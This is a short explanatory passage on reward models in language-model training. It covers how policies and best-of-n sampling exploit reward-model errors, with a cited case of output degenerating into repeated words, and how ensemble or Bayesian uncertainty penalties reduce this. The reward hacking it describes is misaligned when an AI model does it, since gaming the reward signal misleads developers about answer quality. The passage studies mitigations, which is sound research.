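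### Reward models

Developers often train language models further to produce answers that score highly under a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. Alternatively, best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods favour answers whose scores are too high, so they exploit the reward model's errors much as an adversarial attack does. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) shows an extreme case, in which a language model's answer about a charitable company degenerated into repetitions of "quality" and "compliance".

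Averaging several reward models can cancel errors that differ between them. A more cautious score also subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$r_{\text{cautious}} = \bar{r} - k\,s$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the members' mean reward, $s$ is their standard deviation and $k$ sets the penalty. Suppose one answer has a mean reward of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has 3 and 0.5. With $k = 1$ the scores are 2 and 2.5, so the system chooses the second answer. Under a linearised Laplace approximation, the mean reward equals the original network's reward. Averaging alone therefore changes nothing, and any protection has to come from the penalty.

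Early tests used ensembles of separately trained reward models, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two of the main studies. Coste and co-authors found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models' errors. Eisenstein and co-authors also found a reduction, but some exploitation remained because all the members made some of the same errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pre-trained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

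This finding raises a concern about Bayesian adapters, whose members share their pre-training. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* applied a Laplace approximation to a reward model's adapter and reported less exploitation of the reward model in best-of-$n$ sampling. But if every member has learned to overrate long answers, they will all give a long, poor answer a similarly high score, and the penalty for disagreement will be small.

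More recent work uses uncertainty about rewards in other ways. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a distribution over the reward itself from a few examples supplied at the time of use, without a posterior over the network's weights. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) keeps a weight posterior, but only over the roughly 512 weights of the last layer, and uses its uncertainty to choose which pairs of answers people should compare next. The new comparisons can correct errors where the sampled reward models disagree, but choosing them this way is unlikely to uncover errors that all the models share.
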